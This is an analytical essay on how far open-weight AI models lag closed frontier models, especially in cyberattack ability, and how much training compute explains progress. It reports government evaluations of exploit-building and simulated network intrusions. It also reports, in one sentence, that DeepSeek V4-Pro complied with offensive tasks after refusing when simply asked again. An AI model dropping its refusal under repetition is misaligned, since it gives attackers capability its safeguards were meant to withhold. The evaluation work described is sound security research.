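The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

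AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks. One, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan. A weakness in planning would matter more for general AI, since sustained planning is useful for almost any task.

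AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it found for open models released between January and September 2025. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the closed models they matched all came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has recorded.

CAISI reached a similar figure by a different method. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

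p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ−δ)))

and then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. This lets it compare models that did not all take the same tests. It reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a task that one model solves half the time is one that a model 400 points stronger solves 91% of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February, which makes the lag four months. For its abilities overall the lag was six months, so in this case the open model was closer to the frontier in a dangerous skill than in general.

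An open model that trails closed ones by only four months can still be much less capable. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, CAISI gave the open model GLM-5.2 a score of 21%, against 57% for the closed model Mythos Preview.

Kimi K3 arrived a month after GLM-5.2 and narrowed the gap. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench and The Last Ones in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The average ExploitBench score for leading US models comes from Forkast (2026), a news site.

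| Model | ExploitBench | Average steps reached in The Last Ones (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 28.5 |

The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is running arbitrary code on the target's machine. The leading US models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. But K3 completed the whole of The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once given initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is only weak evidence about well-protected targets.

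K3 looks stronger in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which found it especially good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. Building a new browser exploit is harder, but many real intrusions don't require one.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives a longer lag than AISI did. The estimate uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*). The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

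Most of the apparent growth in the lag, from 4–7 months in July to 6–7 months in October, comes from counting from different dates. AISI counted back from the day each open model came out, while Epoch counted back from October. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, and counting from then, the model was only four to five months behind.

In October, six months after the April jumps, no open model on the index had matched Mythos Preview. The lag behind it on that index will therefore be longer than six months, even though open models had matched the closed models of February in about four months. Measuring the age of the closed models that open models have already matched misses this longer lag, which can't be measured until an open model catches up.

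Measurements of the lag also leave out price. AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with the closed model, an attacker could make about 70 with the open one. V4-Pro was clearly worse on these networks. Repeated attempts do not help if a model always gets stuck at the same step, but they help a lot if it succeeds occasionally, as Kimi K3 did. AISI also found that safeguards were barely an obstacle. When V4-Pro refused a task, it complied after being asked again a few times.

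### Models that closed developers keep back

All of these measurements compare open models with closed models that outsiders could test. Epoch points out that closed developers do not always release their best models, for reasons of safety, competition or business. Open models must therefore trail the companies' internal models by more than the measured lag. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release, the full lag is seven months rather than the measured four.

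Outsiders rarely know how long the first of those periods is, and it can change. If the leading companies hold models back for longer, the measured lag will shrink even though open models are no better than before. If the companies stopped releasing new models altogether, open models would catch up with the public frontier, and the measured lag would fall to zero while the companies' real lead kept growing. So a falling lag is good evidence that open developers are catching up only if closed developers are releasing their models about as promptly as they used to.

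Which lag matters depends on the question. AISI wants to know how long defenders with access to the best closed models have to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can get a similar model without safeguards. That lag should be measured from when defenders get access, and a model used only inside its developer's offices gives most of them no time to prepare. The time it takes to reproduce a capability should be measured from when the first developer has it. The reply from compute is about reproducing capability, so the relevant lag is this longer one, which nobody outside the companies can measure.

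### What a short lag could mean

A short lag does not show what is holding trailing developers back. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 is weak at building exploits and suggests distillation as a possible explanation.

The choice of measurement also affects whether the lag is shorter than the difference in compute would predict. If the leaders have ten times the followers' compute and effective compute grows 24-fold a year, compute alone would roughly account for the 8 to 10 months measured on private benchmarks, but the four months on Epoch's index would be far too short. If effective compute grows only 6-fold a year, even a ten-month lag implies a compute ratio of less than five, so both lags would be shorter than a tenfold ratio predicts.

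Amazon's result suggests that a model's lag is not a direct measure of its developer's compute. Amazon is one of the largest owners of data centres in the world, yet its open model was 175 days behind at release, nearly three times as far as Moonshot's. Amazon may have used little of its compute on that model, or it may have lacked something that Moonshot had, and the lag alone does not show which.

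We also can't tell from a lag what would happen if the frontier stopped moving. If every closed developer froze its models tomorrow, open developers who make their own discoveries would catch up after a few months and then move ahead. Those who depend on the leaders' methods and outputs would slow down as they got closer and might never catch up. Both groups could be four months behind today. The difference between them matters a great deal for a rule that closes general models or slows the leaders, but no one has been able to observe it because the frontier has kept moving for as long as researchers have measured the lag.

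An open model can trail the frontier and still be dangerous. According to Epoch's list of its work on open-weight models, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public, but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each cost about $1,000. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the cyber frontier at the time. This kind of harm depends on whether a model can beat the defences it faces, and a six-month lag doesn't guarantee that it can't. It is now hard to claim that open models are still harmless, at least for cyberattacks.

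The lag also describes only the best open model, and very few organisations can build one like Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A university or small company that tried to train its own general model would be much further behind, although it could download K3 and build on it. Running a model is easier than training one. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, but the people who run these models on their own computers don't have to train them.

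Narrow models are almost absent from these measurements. A protein model has no ECI score because the tests cannot be run on it. Epoch's data include some open models specialised for code, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, but that model belongs to a family of general language models, so its score is little evidence of what someone could build without a general model. No one has measured how far a newcomer starting with only narrow models would trail the leading companies, which is the lag that would matter if only narrow models could be open.

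## Statistical studies of how much capability compute explains

A trailing developer can stay close to the leaders by having nearly as much compute as they do, or by using less compute more efficiently. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know how much compute went into each model. For most closed models, only the developers know that figure, and everyone else works with estimates.

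### Comparing models one by one

For an open model the estimate is usually simple. A standard rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (or weights), and D is the number of tokens the model trained on. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these models N includes only that fraction. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to about 36 trillion tokens. Developers of closed models rarely publish N or D, so outsiders have to infer them from evidence such as the price of using the model.

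Epoch pairs such estimates with scores on its capabilities index, the ECI, and grades how far it trusts each one.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, closed) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version (open) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 142 |
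| Grok 4 (xAI, closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148 |

On these figures, Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 while using about an eleventh of the compute. It also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the three models may be equally good or rank in a different order. Even so, the table suggests that compute alone does not determine what a developer can build.

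It is also hard to derive a reliable rate of progress from these figures. If we treat K2.5 as having matched GPT-5, the compute needed fell 11-fold in under six months, or about 170-fold a year. Starting from Grok 4 instead gives about 3,000-fold a year. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 only a month later with less than a seventh of the compute, which implies an implausible rate of roughly a hundred-billion-fold a year. Either xAI used its compute much less efficiently than OpenAI, or at least one of the two speculative compute estimates is badly wrong.

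Comparisons like these are also subject to selection bias, because the table contains only models that were good for their time. Among good models, compute will look less important than it is, just as height looks unimportant among professional basketball players.

The compute column leaves out training runs that crashed or disappointed, the experiments that taught the developer how to set up the final run, and the training of any teacher model. A later essay from Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the compute. A table like this one would list only the 3% and omit the compute used to train BERT. That is appropriate if the next developer can use the same teacher, but misleading when assessing a rule that would take the teacher away.

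Compute estimates may also undercount post-training. Epoch estimates that Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 used the same compute, 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, although GLM-4.7, released three months later, scored three points higher. Z.ai may have found better methods, or it may have used more compute for post-training than the estimate includes.

Kimi K2.5 is the latest model for which Epoch lists both a score and compute. Epoch lists a score but no compute for Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, all from April 2026.

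### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that many of the models had used considerably less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

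Outside estimates of training compute can be far off. In a reply to backslashN, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov recalls having guessed that the early Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov used a figure about a quarter as large, but only halved the number of chips. This is because Nesov now assumes the training used 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about half as fast as 8-bit arithmetic. So an outsider can't work out how many chips a run needed from the FLOP count alone, even if the count is correct.

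The disclosure shrinks the apparent compute gap between leading and trailing developers. Kimi K2.5's estimated compute is about a seventeenth of 10^26 FLOP, so a Claude model under that ceiling used at most 17 times as much. If it used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which the disclosure allows, the ratio was only 3.4. With effective compute growing 24-fold a year, a 17-fold gap implies a lag of almost 11 months, and a 3.4-fold gap implies less than five. Nearly all the measured lags fall in that range. Distillation and copied methods may therefore explain less of a short lag than they seemed to when people thought the leaders used several times more compute.

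However, the disclosure does not support the argument that compute still limits who can build dangerous AI. If Anthropic can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, governments would have to detect smaller training runs than many of them have assumed, which is directly relevant to the thresholds they write into law.

Anthropic's "most" allows exceptions, and these could be the strongest models. Nesov suspects that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 FLOP and guesses 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. Nesov also guesses that methods which arrived in 2026 after Fable 5's pretraining cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third. If so, matching Fable 5 today would still take 10^26 FLOP. These are one person's guesses, but few others exist for late 2026.

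Anthropic also gave no compute figures for models it has not released. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the ECI, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. Because the ceiling covers only released models, we cannot use it to work out how much compute that extra capability took. It is also unclear how Anthropic counts a training run shared by several releases, or one that trained a teacher for a smaller model.

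Anthropic's figure also may not apply to its rivals. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do, though Anthropic cannot see their data.

Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that developers still need enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but that they may become able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan's reason is that algorithms have improved so fast that they have contributed more to recent gains in capability than compute has.

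The size of the final run might therefore not be the binding constraint, even for a company that wants more chips. This complicates the argument that compute limits who can build dangerous general AI. A developer that invents its own methods needs a lot of compute, but much of it goes to work other than one large run. A developer that gets its methods from others can skip many of the experiments and then needs compute only for the final run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the two uses as separate things to measure, proposing that companies report how they allocate their compute.

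### Splitting progress into scale and method

A regression can use hundreds of models at once, which reduces the trouble with hand-picked pairs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a study by three researchers at MIT, is the most thorough attempt so far. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, nearly all of them open. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, to four things:

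- the compute that went into training it
- when it came out, which captures methods that the whole field shares
- who made it, which captures advantages that one developer keeps to itself (the "secret sauce")
- whatever is left over, which belongs to the individual model

The analysis uses log-odds because scores cannot exceed 100%. Ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which would take a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

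They estimate each factor's share by adding the factors to the regression in every possible order and averaging how much each one improves the fit. Compute accounts for 32% of the differences in score among all 809 models, and for 45% among the 122 from ten major developers. Across the samples, shared progress accounts for 3% to 10% and the developer for 14% to 34%. The individual model accounts for 32% to 47%, at least as much as compute in most samples.

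Even after allowing for who made a model and when, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency performs as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times as much compute. Some of these differences are deliberate, since developers tune models for different purposes, and some are probably luck. A developer that knew how to make every training run go well would gain more than it would from ten times the chips. But a developer with plenty of chips can try again when a run goes badly.

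At the frontier, by contrast, the MIT researchers attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. They also break down two changes over the period. The best model's score on the test rose from 30% (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 85% (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), and the size of the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15% fell.

| Source of the change, in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
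|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first column, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. In the second, better methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute. The researchers conclude that developers without access to fast-growing compute will probably fall behind at the frontier, though they can still build good small models. These results are some of the best evidence for the argument that frontier-scale compute still limits who can build dangerous general AI.

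This result, however, depends heavily on the study's estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, which is 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27. That is 60 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 and 8 times its estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI has not published the figure, and the researchers took their estimates for large closed models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website whose numbers they describe as very uncertain. If the GPT-4.5 estimate were ten times too high, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, at the same 0.79 per tenfold increase, and GPT-4.5 would look much less wasteful than it does in the table.

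The 0.79 may itself be too high for large models. When the researchers split the major developers' models into a larger and a smaller half, ten times more compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 in the smaller half but only 0.47 in the larger one. With the lower figure and a tenth of the compute, scale would explain about half of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. This calculation is crude because changing the data would also change the fit, but it suggests that estimates of scale's share can range from about half to more than all of the improvement, depending on the assumptions.

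To check for this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, and scale remained the largest source of improvement at the frontier. That finding is therefore fairly solid, although the 80% to 90% figure is uncertain.

The more serious limitation is that the study leaves out reasoning models, which work through problems at length in text before they answer. The researchers excluded ten, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. When they included these ten, scale mattered less at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

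This exclusion matters because reasoning models took over the frontier before the study's period ended. The study's best model, GPT-4.5, scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, according to Anthropic's December figures as reported by 机器之心. OpenAI's o1, released earlier, scored 142.5. The study's regression therefore explains the frontier only for non-reasoning models, which developers were already moving away from.

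In the same figures, models with nearly the same pretraining loss have different scores. Pretraining loss, meaning the loss before any later training, was almost identical for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which implies that they had similar starting points, yet they scored about 127, 142.5 and 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.5. Post-training and longer thinking when answering must account for most of these gains. Both use compute, and nobody outside the companies knows how much, so the gains should not be attributed to better methods alone. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the two companies measure loss on different data and that Anthropic tested the models in different configurations. This rules out fine comparisons between the companies, but the gains within each company are too large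 to dismiss.

A regression on finished models also can't show what would happen if a developer got ten times more compute and nothing else. Companies with more chips tend to have more money, data and experienced staff. The study controls for differences between developers that stay constant, but a growing company usually gets more of everything at once, and the regression will attribute some of the improvement from those other resources to compute.

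The developer effects are similarly ambiguous. Microsoft appears about 60 times more efficient with its compute than the average small developer, while DeepSeek appears only 2.3 times more efficient. This 26-fold gap probably doesn't reflect only a difference in knowledge about training language models. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which Epoch AI cites as a good example of what synthetic data can do. If a stronger model wrote the training data, part of Microsoft's apparent efficiency comes from the compute another developer used to train that model. The MIT researchers include teacher models among the things that a developer effect may contain.

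The same goes for the 50-fold reduction in the second column. The small model there is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down one of its larger models and retraining the smaller version with the larger one as a teacher. The 50-fold figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

These data can also be used to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls. In the MIT study, shared methods reduced that compute by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of three periods, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the midpoints of those two periods. This is close to the threefold annual reduction that Ho and colleagues found in their 2024 study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023.

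Ho and another group returned to the question in December 2025. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. They first put 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Then they assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and the quality of its methods b:

C = k × log(F) + b

The constant k measures how much capability a given increase in compute adds. Estimating it requires models that differ in compute but not in methods, so they use 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama family. They can then use k to subtract the effect of compute from every other model's capability and see how b has risen over time. With base-10 logarithms, the yearly gain in efficiency is 10^(Δb/k), where Δb is the yearly rise in b.

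An invented example shows how much the efficiency estimate depends on k. Suppose b rises by 0.3 a year. If tenfold compute adds 0.4 to capability, efficiency improves 5.6-fold a year. If it adds 0.3, efficiency improves 10-fold, and if it adds 0.6, efficiency improves 3.2-fold. Ho and colleagues attribute much of their uncertainty to k, and a dozen Llama models are a small sample from which to estimate it.

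The study excludes models known to be distilled, because the student model's compute would overstate its efficiency. As a check, the researchers also tracked which model reached each capability level with the least compute over time. The estimated efficiency gains ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year depending on the level, with a median of about 10-fold. The researchers put this analysis in an appendix because they have little confidence in it.

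Another analysis, of models released between 2023 and 2025, relies mainly on that simpler method, on the grounds that it needs fewer assumptions. It uses Epoch's compute estimates and the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. At every five-point step on the index, it picks out each model that reached that level with less compute than any model before it, then fits a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall each year. A weighted average, with weights the analyst chose by judgement, is 57-fold, usually rounded to 60. At those rates, the compute needed halves every two or three months.

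Two of Alibaba's models offer a quick check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall roughly 40-fold a year, which is consistent with the statistical findings. But this is one pair from one company, and other pairs could give very different rates, as Grok 4 and GPT-5 do.

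A few inefficient models explain only a little of the higher figures, though critics had suspected they were responsible. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used a great deal of compute for what they could do. If the trend line for some level of ability starts with one of them, any competent later model will make progress look very fast, even if the field has learned nothing new. The objection is sound in principle, but when the analyst removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic who had raised the point accepted this.

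The same critic also objected that the results vary too much to be a reliable measurement, and this objection still holds. Most of the lines are fitted to between two and eight models. One level of ability gives a twofold fall each year, while the next level down gives a 30,000-fold fall. Adding models with less certain compute estimates, including Grok 4, produces one rate with 16 zeros. The median is much steadier than the average, which is a reason to prefer the median of 16 over the average of 60.

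Even 16 may be a little high. Newer developers tune their models to public tests more heavily, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also tend to reason at length, so they use less compute in training partly because they use more on each answer. Missing data also bias the estimate upward. The first model to reach some level may have been a closed one like o1, with modest compute that nobody outside could estimate, and the trend line then starts with a later, less efficient model. If outsiders have also overestimated the compute of the closed models they do include, as they did with Claude, those lines start too high and fall too steeply.

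Still, the two sides' forecasts ended up fairly close. For the year after September 2025, the analyst forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and the critic forecast about 13-fold. Both thought a threefold annual fall was too slow.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
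| *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* | Methods shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.5-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Methods in general, leaving out distilled models | About 6-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, simple method | Cheapest model at each level | About 10-fold (2 to 400) |
| Analysis of 2023–2025 models | Cheapest model at each level | 16-fold (median) or 57-fold (weighted average) |

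The essay from Epoch AI reviews many such studies, whose estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author guesses about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The author has published some of these estimates and criticizes them. One of the author's papers assumed that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. None of the estimates properly covers post-training, because companies publish too little about it.

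The sources of gains in "algorithmic efficiency" are also less obvious than the term suggests. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models have fairly similar designs, so it is hard to see where a factor of a million could come from. The essay mainly credits better data. Developers used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily, pay experts to write more and have existing models generate the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data.

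If that is right, a trailing developer can make up for some of its missing compute with money and access to a good model. The money is an obstacle for a small group, but a government that monitors only chips would not notice anyone overcoming it. Tiered openness would restrict access to good models.

### Catching up and moving ahead

The higher estimates mostly measure catch-up efficiency, by looking at the model that uses the least compute to reach a level another model has already reached. The efficiency that matters to the leaders is how much further their compute goes this year because their methods are better than last year's.

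In an invented example, a leading company reaches some capability in January with 10^26 FLOP. By December another developer has reached it with 5 × 10^24, so catch-up efficiency has improved 20-fold. The leader also runs another 10^26 FLOP with its latest methods and gets a model that would have needed 5 × 10^26 in January, so its efficiency at the frontier has improved fivefold. Both numbers are correct, but a forecast of either company's progress would be badly wrong if it used the other's number.

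Catching up is easier than leading because the follower knows that the goal is achievable and roughly what kind of system achieves it. The follower may also be able to read about the methods or hire people who used them. Most importantly, it can train on the leader's outputs, an option the leader did not have. Smaller runs are also cheaper to repeat, so the follower can afford more attempts.

Efficiency at the frontier could instead look very high if extra compute adds less and less capability there, because even a modest improvement in method would then match the effect of an enormous increase in compute. It is unclear how strong this effect is for practical tasks. Efficiency is also harder to measure at the frontier, because the figure depends on how well last year's methods would have done with far more compute, and companies seldom run old methods at that scale.

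Catch-up efficiency is the kind that matters for how a dangerous ability spreads once it exists somewhere. The choice of estimate makes a large difference. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP in January 2026. A year later, matching its capability would take about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP if the requirement falls threefold a year, 3.6 × 10^23 if it falls 16-fold, and 1.0 × 10^23 if it falls 57-fold. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help more in larger runs, so small runs may not get the full benefit.

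But all these catch-up rates come from years when followers could download strong general models and copy stronger ones. Without that help, the rate might fall towards the three- to sixfold that studies find when they look at shared methods or leave out distilled models. It could probably fall even lower, because shared methods spread partly through open general models and the papers that come with them.

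## Experiments on building general ability from open models

This section looks at people who have started from someone else's weights, because regressions on finished models can't show how far a newcomer would get that way.

### What a downloaded model is worth

Anyone who downloads a model's weights benefits from the compute that someone else paid for to train it, and pays only for any training they add. For example, in March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool, released Composer 2, a software engineering model that reads a codebase, runs commands and makes changes. The launch post didn't name a base model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users then spotted references to Kimi, and Cursor confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Moonshot also confirmed this in a statement that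 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced.

According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued K2.5's pretraining on a large body of data, most of it code. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, in close copies of the environment its customers use. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training.

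We can turn that share into operations. Epoch AI estimates K2.5's training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. As a check, Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5* counts roughly 32 trillion training tokens, and the model uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so the rule of thumb 6 × N × D gives 6.1 × 10^24. If Epoch's figure is a quarter of the total, then:

total = 5.8 × 10^24 / 0.25 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Cursor's part of that is about 1.7 × 10^25, three times the compute Moonshot had used on the base. The next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same weights and added more compute. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart from Cursor that attributes 85% of the total to Cursor, 7.5% to Kimi K2 and 7.5% to the training that turned K2 into K2.5. BestHub is a weak source, but the even split between the last two fits Hugging Face's token counts of about 15 trillion for each.

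| Model | Compute in the downloaded base (FLOP) | Added by Cursor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |

These totals are rough, partly because it is unclear what Cursor counted. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at problems, and chips usually perform fewer operations per hour doing this than in pretraining. If Cursor measured its share in chip-hours, its share of the operations was smaller.

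By these figures, starting from open weights saved Cursor only a quarter of Composer 2's training compute and 15% of Composer 2.5's. This supports the argument that compute is still a limit, because a company that started with one of the best open models still used several times more compute than it had taken to train that model.

But the weights saved Cursor more than the FLOP count in the table, which leaves out Moonshot's experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases that finding on the accounts of OpenAI and two Chinese developers of open models, MiniMax and Z.ai. If Moonshot is similar, the weights saved Cursor at least twice the compute in the table, as well as the work of hiring people who can pretrain a trillion-parameter model.

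How much Cursor's training improved the model depends on the test.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 | 76.8 |

A large gain on CursorBench is unsurprising, because the benchmark comes from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers and Composer trained inside Cursor's software. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing, Composer scores 8.6 points higher than K2.5 when Cursor runs both models. But Moonshot reports 73.0 for K2.5 in its own set-up, which is less than a point below Composer's score.

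Independent results for Composer 2.5 are more convincing. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it scored 63 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, against 65 for GPT-5.5 and 67 for Claude Opus 4.7, each running in its developer's own tool at a high setting. A task cost $0.44 with Composer and $4.14 with Opus. Cursor, a company outside the frontier labs, therefore started from an open model and came close to the best public models in one important domain, coding.

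This still took substantial compute. Composer 2.5's total of 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP is more than a third of 10^26, the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. Cursor's part of Composer 2 would take about 12 million H100-hours at 40% of the chip's rated speed, or roughly 5,600 chips for three months. That falls between the 10,000 chips that Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find and the 1,000 they are unsure about. The chips also didn't have to be in one place. Cursor ran the job across three regions, with clusters in the US and Europe generating the attempts. Each cluster needed only weight updates of a few gigabytes, which it fetched through ordinary cloud storage.

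Cursor's later decisions are also evidence. When it announced a partnership with SpaceX, Cursor wrote that every increase in compute had made its models better and that it had been "bottlenecked by compute". In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, that is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reports that the new model has at least 1.5 trillion parameters, is not built on Kimi, is intended for more than programming, and uses more than 100,000 chips for training. In July, SpaceXAI released the first model that the two companies had trained together, according to Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026).

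Once Cursor could get enough chips, it stopped building on the open model. The open model may have been holding Cursor back, as a defender of the reply from compute would predict. But Cursor had also just been through an embarrassing argument about hiding a Chinese base model, and its new partner owned one of the largest clusters in the world. Either of these could have led to the same decision.

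### How far reinforcement learning goes

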